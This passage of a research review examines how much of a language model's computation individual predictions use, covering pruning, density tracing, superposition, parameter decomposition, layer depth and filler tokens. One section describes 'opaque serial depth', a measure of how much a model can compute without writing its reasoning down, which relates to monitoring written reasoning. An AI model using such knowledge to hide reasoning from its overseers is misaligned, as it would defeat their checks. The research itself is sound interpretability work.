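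The test format also hid damage. Wen and colleagues looked at questions the original model could answer both in writing and by choosing from four options. After pruning, the model could no longer write the answer but still chose the right option for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Most benchmarks for pruned models use multiple choice, so they would count these answers as correct.

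Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which is vaguer but not false. The scoring counted the vaguer answer as wrong, so some of the measured loss may be a change of style. The first token of the expected answer had dropped only to third place in the pruned model's ranking. Across the questions where the pruned model could choose the right answer but not write it, the median rank of the right first token was 3.5.

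The pruned model could therefore still produce many of the correct answers. Pruning lowered the share of questions that the model answered correctly with its single most likely answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer among ten samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Including one worked example in the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Sampling helped much less in Bengali and Telugu, where it recovered only 12% of the failures. The smaller Qwen3 models also lost the ability to choose the right option, which looks more like real loss. Because every question came with a passage, the experiment provides little evidence about whether pruning erases facts stored in the weights.

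The languages in the calibration text affect which languages pruning harms. Calibrating on all nine languages improved the pruned Qwen model's results in both formats, although the gap between writing and choosing stayed the same. But *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which removes whole blocks instead of single weights, found that a balanced mixture helped Llama in Hindi and Marathi and made it sharply worse in Tamil.

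It is unclear whether language models lose rare knowledge first when they are pruned. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that in medical image classifiers, accuracy generally fell earlier and more severely on rare diseases than on common ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found the opposite pattern inside three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recurring patterns called features, and found that rare features survived pruning far better than frequent ones. Both findings can be true, because a rare disease may depend on common features, and a feature can survive without the model still using it correctly.

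Pruning can also damage long answers in ways that short tests would not show. Nguyen and colleagues pruned models that write out a long chain of thought, up to 16,384 tokens, and tested them on hard math problems. The table covers problems that one 7-billion-parameter model had solved before pruning.

| Weights removed | Solved | Finished with a wrong answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
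| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional failures came from answers that never ended. The model kept repeating earlier reasoning, often in nearly identical paragraphs. With 60% of the weights removed, 41% of the unfinished answers already contained the right result, which typically appeared after about 2,100 tokens. On a separate set of competition problems, allowing four times as many tokens barely changed accuracy.

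Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from the model failing to stop rather than reasoning badly. They partly undid the damage without changing the weights, by adding to the activations a fixed vector that pushed the model toward finishing. This is good evidence for their explanation, but failure to stop probably doesn't account for all of the loss, because most of the unfinished answers did not contain the right result. Accuracy among finished answers stayed above 90%, but those may have been the easier problems.

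### How much computation one prediction needs

Pruning removes the same weights for every input. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues instead estimated, for each input, how much of a model's computation is enough to reproduce its prediction.

They describe a forward pass as a graph. Each node is the set of activations for one token at one stage of the model, and each edge is an operation that contributes to a node. The operation may be an attention head that brings information from one token to another, an MLP, or the residual connection, which passes the existing activations on unchanged. A node's activations are the sum of its incoming edges' contributions, so removing an edge removes one term from the sum.

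To find the edges that matter, they start from the node that produces the prediction and work backward. At each node, they add up the absolute values of the numbers in each incoming edge's contribution and keep the edge if the total is large enough. They then do the same at the nodes those edges come from. The edges they keep form the trace, and they measure its size as a share of all the edges. Finally, they set every other edge to zero and check how much the prediction changes.

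Their measure of change is the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that the full model and the trace give to every token v in the vocabulary:

δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − P_trace(v)|

Suppose that after "New" the full model gives "York" a probability of 0.7, "Jersey" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.1, while the trace gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with the extra 0.2 spread over the other tokens. The distance is half of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.2. A distance of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 means no overlap.

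Lowering the threshold for keeping an edge makes the trace larger and the error smaller. Kervadec and colleagues plot the error ε against the trace size s and define the density of the computation as the area under this curve:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

If the error falls in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density, which is the area under that line, is 0.5. If it falls in a straight line to 0 when the trace has 10% of the edges, the density is 0.05. In practice, they estimated the area from 15 thresholds.

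They applied this to 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text averaging 20 words. On average, the error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew. In OLMo 2 7B, traces with 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, but most of the other probabilities were still wrong. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally compute densely.

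Density also varied widely between inputs. For OLMo 2 7B, a sentence about someone who found a piece of music "downright painful" had a density of 0.5, and a passage on the history of mathematics in social analysis had 0.8. Inputs that led to dense computation in one model tended to do so in others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Predicting rare words took denser computation than predicting common ones. Density was also higher when a model was less certain of the next token, though this correlation was weak (0.06 to 0.28).

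The method has limits that affect the "dense" conclusion. It ranks edges by magnitude, but a small contribution may change the prediction when a large one has no effect. It also replaces removed edges with zero, which can produce activations unlike any the model normally has, so some of the error may come from that rather than from missing information. A more basic problem is that the search finds a sufficient set of edges but doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest. A large trace therefore can't establish that the model needs that many edges.

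About three months later, the same researchers found much smaller sets of edges after changing how they ranked edges (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*). They scored each edge by its share of everything arriving at the same node, rather than by its raw magnitude compared across the whole model, and always added the highest-scoring edge available. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% reproduced the top 40–60% of the probability. Adding more edges after that improved the results only slowly.

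The texts were longer this time, about 40 words on average, so the two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the extra length can hardly explain a drop from 30% to 0.1%. The new method overturned the first paper's main conclusion but not its findings about inputs. Models still agreed on which inputs needed more computation (an average correlation of 0.52), and rare words still needed more than common ones.

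Even 0.1% of the edges can involve a large share of the parameters. The second paper describes a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, which has about 5 million edges when it reads 100 tokens. Over 99% of them belong to attention, because every head has a separate edge for each pair of tokens. Only about 3,100 belong to MLPs, one per token in each layer, except in the last layer, where only the final token counts. But in Qwen3-14B, MLPs made up about 20% of the edges in the traces that recovered the most likely token. With the same proportion in the example model, a trace of 0.1% of the edges, or 5,000, would include about 1,000 of the 3,100 MLP edges, and each of those represents a computation that uses all of an MLP's weights.

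Pruning half of a model's weights can remove much of its ability in Swahili, even though 0.1% of its edges can be enough to predict the most likely next word of an English sentence. These results are compatible because they were measured in different units, with different error tolerances and on different test data. A claim that a model uses 15% of itself to debug a Python script has no definite meaning until someone specifies the unit, the tolerated error and the test data.

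## Splitting the weights into parts: how few are causally needed for one token

Researchers count weights when pruning and neurons when measuring sparsity because networks are built from those units. But training doesn't necessarily give each unit a single function. If the same neuron responds to French text, chess notation and web addresses, removing it to erase the network's chess knowledge will damage something else too. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to divide up the weights, so that each part has one function and a given token needs only a few of the parts.

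### Why neurons and single weights are poor units

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated things. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". A layer's dimensions are the separate numbers in its activations.

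*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colors that have to share two dimensions. One way to fit them in is to point them in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Color | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer measures how much of a color is present by multiplying the two activations by that color's two numbers and adding the products. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the network recovers three values from two numbers without error. If red and green are both present, their numbers add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and red and green each read 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference. If all three colors are present, their numbers cancel out and every reading is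 0.

The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. If each color appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain a color contain more than one. Shi and colleagues describe an even tighter case, in which two features share one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but with ReLU the error almost disappears as the features become rarer.

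Researchers at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks learn to do this. They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower layer and reconstruct the list. When the features occurred often, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it represented more features than the layer had dimensions. The researchers hypothesized that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which few neurons are active at once.

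Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. Features can have perpendicular directions, which don't interfere at all, and still involve the same neurons because the directions don't line up with them. The same thing can happen with weights. Take a matrix that handles two features, one that always arrives as two equal activations, such as 3 and 3, and one that arrives as opposite activations, such as 3 and −3. Each of its four weights is the sum of a contribution to the first feature and a contribution to the second:

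| | Weight on first activation | Weight on second activation |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 = 1 + 2 | −1 = 1 − 2 |
| Second output | −1 = 1 − 2 | 3 = 1 + 2 |

For activations of 3 and 3, the outputs are 6 and 6. Setting any one weight to zero changes the outputs, so the whole matrix is needed when weights are tested one at a time. For example, without the −1 in the top row, the outputs are 9 and 6.

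But the matrix is also the sum of two simpler matrices, one with the weights 1, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 2, −2, −2 and 2. The second turns equal activations into zero, so removing it leaves the outputs at 6 and 6. Only one of the two parts is needed for this input, even though removing any single weight from the original matrix would change the outputs.

In ordinary models, researchers have to search for meaningful parts, but different training can make the architecture's own units more meaningful. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The parts that handled particular tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights.

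### How parameter decomposition finds the parts

Parameter decomposition is a way of finding such parts automatically. Bushnaq and colleagues used a version of it to take apart their 67-million-parameter model. It begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece c consists of two lists of numbers, v and u. The piece multiplies the incoming activations by v and adds up the products to get a single number. It then multiplies u by that number and adds the result to the output. In the example above, the second part is a rank-one piece with v = (1, −1) and u = (2, −2). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix.

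A matrix can be split in many ways. The matrix in the example could also be split into two rank-one pieces, one for its left column and one for its right, but then both features would need both pieces. The method therefore looks for a split in which each token needs few pieces.

To do this, it trains a second network, the causal importance function, which gives every piece a score between 0 and 1 for each token. A score of 1 means the piece has to stay. A score of 0 means that removing all or part of it should make no difference. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

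m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the piece's score and r is a number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the piece stays whole whatever r is. If g is 0, r alone determines how much of the piece remains. The method then compares the output with the original model's and adjusts both the pieces and the scoring network to reduce the difference. A penalty on high scores keeps the number of needed pieces low, and another on pieces that many tokens need encourages the method to split them into more specialized ones.

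None of this reduces the compute needed to run the model. Judging by its dimensions, the scoring network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyzes. It also uses later tokens in the text, which the model doesn't have when it makes a prediction.

### Why every combination has to be removable

Suppose that, for some token, one piece raises the score of "York" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5. A test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would count both as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues require that any combination of unneeded pieces can be removed, in whole or in part, without changing the output, so both pieces count as needed.

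The paper uses an extreme case to show why the weaker test isn't enough. For every text in the training data, one could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text, and score it as needed only there. Each text would then need only one piece, and the output would be perfect with all the others removed. But these pieces would form a lookup table, unrelated to how the model works. The stricter test rules this out because leaving some of the other texts' pieces switched on would ruin the output.

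The stricter test also lets researchers combine results from different texts. If two texts need different sets of pieces, a model with both sets should handle both texts.

No one can test every combination of parts, so methods differ in which ones they try. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They argue that even if a network spread the fact that the sky is blue over many neurons in several layers, the fact would still correspond to a single direction in the space of all parameters, which one could remove when the fact was irrelevant. Their method estimated each part's importance from gradients (how the output responds to small changes) and kept only the most important parts, and the researchers had to choose in advance how many to keep. Each part was as large as the whole network,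 so the method took a lot of computation, and they tested it only on tiny networks whose workings they already knew.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces and the learned scores. Its method removes unneeded pieces by random amounts, so every combination has some chance of being tested. This work too used toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the method to transformers and found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

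Random removal rarely produces the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of their language model with random removal alone, a deliberate search found combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes this kind of search in training. An optimizer repeatedly adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then changes the pieces and scores to reduce the damage.

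### 205 pieces for an average token

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 weight matrices in the model's layers, but not to the embedding table, which holds more than half of the parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces. By the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

| Layer | Pieces in use | Needed per token, on average | Share |
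|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The number of pieces in use doesn't seem to depend much on the number allowed. In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, and 6,500 to 7,000 pieces were in use each time, by a slightly different criterion. With transcoders, an older type of method that approximates a model's MLPs with wider, sparser layers, the number in use rose roughly in line with the number allowed.

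The 98% of pieces that one token doesn't need still count as in use because other tokens need them. On average, a piece is needed for about one token in 49. Some are needed far more often, including two that together direct the model's attention to the preceding token and are needed for 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Others are highly specialized, such as one that responds to the eyes of emoticons like ":)". The researchers changed only that piece's output list, which made the model complete emoticons with an "o", as a shocked face. This edit is direct evidence that the piece does what its activity suggests, although the researchers had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

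The share of pieces differs from the share of parameters. A piece of an attention matrix has 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and a piece of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 pieces would hold 314,880 numbers if all came from attention and 787,200 if all came from MLPs. The layers have 28.3 million parameters, so the pieces hold between 1.1% and 2.8% as many numbers.

The pieces needed for one token could easily involve almost all of the model's original weights, not just 1.1% to 2.8% of them. When multiplied out, a rank-one piece can contribute to every weight in its matrix, as both pieces did in the two-by-two example, and a token needs eight or nine pieces per matrix on average.

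### How well those pieces reproduce the model

When only the needed pieces run, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, so the typical probability it gives to the correct next token falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 19. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

This percentage exaggerates small differences, because a model improves slowly late in training. Even with every piece switched on and only the remainder term left out, the loss is 2.72, which the original model had reached after 82% of its training compute. Still, by this measure, keeping only the needed pieces loses much of what separates the finished model from an early version. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could have made this score almost perfect by training for it directly, but that this would reward the kind of cheating the lookup table illustrates.

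Removing some combinations of the pieces scored as unneeded also damages the model's predictions. The researchers measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8, so the longest search made the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

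Some of this fragility may be unavoidable. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a theoretical construction for a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. In such a network, each idle piece adds a little noise. If 100 idle pieces each add 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction, but removing only the negative ones leaves about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to call such pieces unneeded, but concede that they are "somewhat" involved in the output.

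To keep the search from exploiting noise in this way, they made it use the same combination for a whole batch of 128 texts. The output still broke down, though they suspect a better decomposition could withstand much more. So the figure of 205 holds for ordinary removals but not for the most harmful ones.

### Attempts on larger models

In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but a September 2026 comparison gives reason for doubt. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method.

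In a test of whether the pieces had recognizable functions, a language model received four passages in which one piece was active and a fifth in which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

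In the two larger models, removing the adversarial method's pieces was about as selective as removing random pieces. The new method ties each piece to a pattern in the model's activations and trains it to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, whereas the adversarial method relies mainly on the model's final output. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the new method's pieces for a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces. For the adversarial method, the figure was 0.9.

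This comparison may not show the adversarial method at its best, because Cao and colleagues invented a rival method and adversarial decomposition needs careful tuning for each new model. It is also weak evidence of how few pieces a large model needs, because they set the average number in advance, at 32 pieces per token for the matrix under study, for all the methods. Their own method also leaves out the requirement that any combination of unneeded pieces be removable, after that requirement gave mixed or negative results in tests. The 2.1% figure is therefore still a measurement of one small model.

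### Why other measurements look dense

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is over a hundred times larger than Bushnaq and colleagues' model. They gave it sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how much more likely it made "are" than "is" as the next word. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce this difference almost perfectly, with all the other neurons set to their average activations. The paper's conclusion about this model is nearly the opposite of Kervadec and colleagues' initial conclusion that language models compute densely.

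| Study | Unit | Treatment of the rest | What the kept parts had to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Removed from the weights | The model's predictions, with some loss |
| Kervadec and colleagues | One attention head's contribution from one token to another, or a whole MLP at one token | Set to zero | The probabilities of all possible next tokens |
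| Arora and colleagues | One MLP neuron at one token | Set to its average | The preference for one verb form over another |

The difference in units alone can explain much of the disagreement. Kervadec and colleagues would count an MLP in the 67-million-parameter model as one part. That MLP contains 4.7 million weights, and all of them would have to stay even if only ten of its rank-one pieces were needed for the token. Their count also covers everything that feeds into one prediction, including the processing of earlier tokens, while the figure of 205 applies to each token separately.

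The studies also differ in how much error they allow. Kervadec and colleagues' density measure depends partly on how many parts are needed to reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, but Bushnaq and colleagues' 205 pieces wouldn't reproduce them exactly. Arora and colleagues set a much easier task, since a circuit can pick the right verb form without being able to predict anything else.

The remaining difference is in how the researchers removed parts and chose which to keep. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their parts to be removable, which avoids some of the error that setting activations to zero can itself cause. Kervadec and colleagues had to use the parts the architecture provides.

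A better choice of parts can also shrink the count. Arora and colleagues got circuits about a hundred times smaller by counting the activations inside each MLP instead of the numbers it outputs. Kervadec and colleagues' later ranking similarly brought the share needed for the most likely token down to about 0.1%.

But the low counts all rely on lenient standards. Using only the 205 pieces loses some accuracy, and Kervadec and colleagues needed many more parts to match the rest of the probabilities. The studies suggest that a small part of a network is enough for a rough prediction, while an exact one depends a little on each of very many parts.

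## How much computation one answer gets: layers, extra tokens and written reasoning

The number of parameters that matter for a prediction is a poor guide to how many steps a network can take in sequence. A network with 16 billion parameters gives each token 64 rounds of processing if designers arrange them in 64 layers, but only 16 rounds if they use 16 wider layers.

In (7 + 5) × 3 − 6, the multiplication needs the result of the addition, and the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication, so the three steps have to happen in order. The sums 7 + 5, 8 + 3 and 9 + 6 also take three operations, but none depends on another, so a single layer could do them all at once.

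A transformer layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, for the current token or the tokens before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps one forward pass can perform. Adding tokens to the prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, because each added token goes through all the layers and the results are available to later tokens. It doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps, because every path from the question to the answer still goes through the layers only once.

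Written reasoning raises the limit on how many rounds of processing a model can do in sequence. If the model writes "12" after adding 7 and 5, that token enters the first layer on the next forward pass, and the model can use all its layers again for the multiplication that follows. With 64 layers, 200 tokens of reasoning allow about 12,800 sequential rounds.

Opaque serial depth measures the longest run of sequential steps that a model can take without writing anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the idea, and the AI safety organization Redwood Research has worked out a version that counts elementary operations instead of layers, since one layer involves many of them. Adding up 768 products in pairs, for example, takes ten rounds. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

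layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 67-million-parameter model described earlier has four layers, a width of 768 and a maximum text length of 512 tokens, so its depth is about 4 × (40 + 9 + 17), or 264. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Writing a longer chain of thought leaves the figure almost unchanged, because each written token ends one unwritten run and starts another. The figure is an upper limit, and a model may take far fewer useful steps than it allows.

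### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested whether large models use their layers to work through a problem in stages. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from the grade-school math test GSM8K.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activations it receives, so researchers could skip a layer by passing the activations on unchanged. They then measured how much this changed later layers' outputs. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little, though it still mattered for the prediction. The late layers seem to adjust the answer separately instead of building on one another's results.

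In another version, they skipped a layer only for the earlier part of a text and looked at how the model processed the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. If the second-half layers had been computing intermediate results for later use, skipping them should have done more damage.

To test whether harder problems use more layers, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

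d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here l is a layer's number and eₗ is its effect on later computation. A four-layer model has a score of 2 if the layers' effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a score of 3 if they are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The score should therefore rise if harder problems rely more on later layers. But it stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that required combining different numbers of facts.

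Linear maps trained to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The middle of the small model, for example, corresponded to the middle of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers, instead of completing that processing early and using the remaining layers for something new.

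Extra layers can still help despite these results. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally performed better, even after controlling for other aspects of size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests that adding layers can improve the prediction even if many of them make similar small updates. The paper estimates that the part of the prediction loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it.

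Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model stops building up new features and starts refining its prediction. The relative depth of that layer stayed about the same across model sizes and across tests of everyday language, grade-school math and competition math. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their layers than the models they were trained from. Hu and colleagues attribute the better reasoning of these models to longer text rather than deeper processing of each token.

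But effective depth depends heavily on the measure. On the everyday-language test, one measure puts the transition in the 32-billion model at layer 43 of 64 and another at layer 61. For the smallest reasoning model, a third measure gives layer 20 on the language test, layer 1 on grade-school math and layer 24 on competition math. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Their results are decent evidence that models don't use far more of their depth on harder tasks, but they can't rule out a modest increase.

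### Evidence that some models do adjust

Averaging over a whole answer could hide such an increase, because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict even when the problem is hard. The depth-score comparison also used only 20 examples per level.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided the averaging by using questions with one-token answers. The questions were short stories about family relationships. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, it takes two links to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longest stories in the main tests had ten links.

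They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to the activations at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

A second test involved changing one relationship in a story and then restoring the original activations at one layer and one token. If this brings back the original answer, that layer and token held the information about the relationship. In longer stories, the models generally began moving this information to other tokens at an earlier layer, which left more layers for combining it. The evidence for this is fairly consistent, but Curth and colleagues call the overall evidence for adaptive depth use in ordinary models limited.

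Training every parameter of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories made the link between difficulty and depth clearer, with answers to harder stories appearing at later layers. However, these models lost their general language ability and did poorly on stories longer than those in training. Training only the attention layers preserved language ability and worked on longer stories, but the logit lens then showed answers to stories of all lengths appearing at similar depths. Ordinary models may be less able to use their layers for reasoning because they also need those layers for predicting text.

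Other training experiments suggest that unused depth isn't inevitable. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on math used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce this pattern. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compared a conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model with models that gained layers gradually during training. The conventional model came close to its final accuracy well before the last layer, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

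On ten-link stories, Curth and colleagues used the logit lens to find the correct answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's final accuracy was only 10%. The model had apparently computed some correct answers that it didn't output. Its top prediction was often a blank line of the kind used in fill-in exercises. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on.

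### Why the amount of computation can vary when depth does not

There is good evidence that some predictions in ordinary text settle earlier than others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked predictions through four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Early layers seem to predict common words, and later layers replace most of those predictions once they have more context.

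Predictions of words like "the" and "of" settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question took several tokens, such as "New York City", the prediction of the first token settled in a later layer than predictions of the tokens that completed the answer.

These findings are consistent with the variation in computation density described earlier, because more operations don't necessarily require later layers. A rare word could require more operations within the same layers, just as adding 50 independent pairs of numbers takes more additions than adding five pairs but no more sequential steps.

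Kervadec and colleagues found that the small core of operations behind a rough prediction was mostly in the early layers, and the refinements were mostly in later ones. The core also varied little between texts. In one Qwen model, the 20% of components that appeared most often accounted for 80% of the core's operations across all inputs. So a model can need more computation for an uncertain prediction without having a way to work through a hard problem in more stages.

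### Removing layers

If late layers only refined predictions, removing some of them should do little harm, and on multiple-choice tests it often does little. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the shortened models on answers generated by the originals. The shortened Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that required writing out an answer, including math and code.

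The gap remained even when the researchers trained shortened models on GSM8K's own training problems, again with answers from the original models, and tested them on new GSM8K problems.

| Model | Original score | After removing layers | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |

Mistral-7B recovered even less, reaching 11.3% compared with 46.1% originally.

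Long answers give errors more chances to build up, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested the models on simple arithmetic, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama sharply lowered accuracy, even though the model didn't have to write any reasoning. In Qwen, removing deeper layers caused frequent arithmetic errors. Removing other layers, including some early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, had little effect.

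A layer can therefore be essential for arithmetic even if few later layers build on its output. Csordás and colleagues' finding is about how layers depend on one another, and it doesn't show that half of a model is idle.

### Extra tokens without extra reasoning

Filler tokens give a model more parallel computation without letting it write down intermediate results. Earlier studies found that language models released before 2024 couldn't use filler tokens without special training. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many newer models could.

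He told models to answer math problems immediately, with only a number. In some runs, he added filler after the problem, usually a count such as "1 2 3" up to 300. In others, he repeated the problem several times. He used 907 mostly easy competition problems and 3,000 generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each. He avoided better-known competition sets because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80–90% of those problems, regardless of difficulty, which suggested that it had memorized the answers.

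On the 907 competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with no additions, 51.0% with filler and 51.2% when it saw each problem five times. On the arithmetic problems, showing each one ten times raised its score from 46.2% to 60.4%. A shorter comparison on arithmetic covered more models:

| Model | Problem shown once | Shown ten times | Filler counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
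| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

The changes for the last three models are small enough to be noise. Parameter count alone doesn't explain which models benefit, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are both large. The effect also depends on the task. Repetition raised the Qwen model's score on competition problems from 31.6% to 35.8%, and filler helped Gemini 3 Pro on those problems but made it much worse at arithmetic.

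Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason for up to 12,000 tokens on the competition problems. It solved 90.6% of them, twice as many as when it had to answer immediately. Filler raised the score about an eighth as much as written reasoning did. The number of tokens alone can't explain this difference, because counting to 3,000 gave a score of 50.2%, slightly lower than counting to 300.

The comparison shows that an immediate answer may reveal little about what the same weights can do with written reasoning. It does not isolate the effect of more sequential steps, because written reasoning also lets a model check its work and try another approach.

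Readers of the post proposed other explanations for the filler effect, including that mentioning "extra space to process the problem" might prompt the model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this by announcing filler but leaving it out, and the score was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither the announcement nor the filler. When he included the filler but called it a distraction, the score was 51.1%. The filler tokens themselves therefore seem to raise the score, at least for Opus 4.5.

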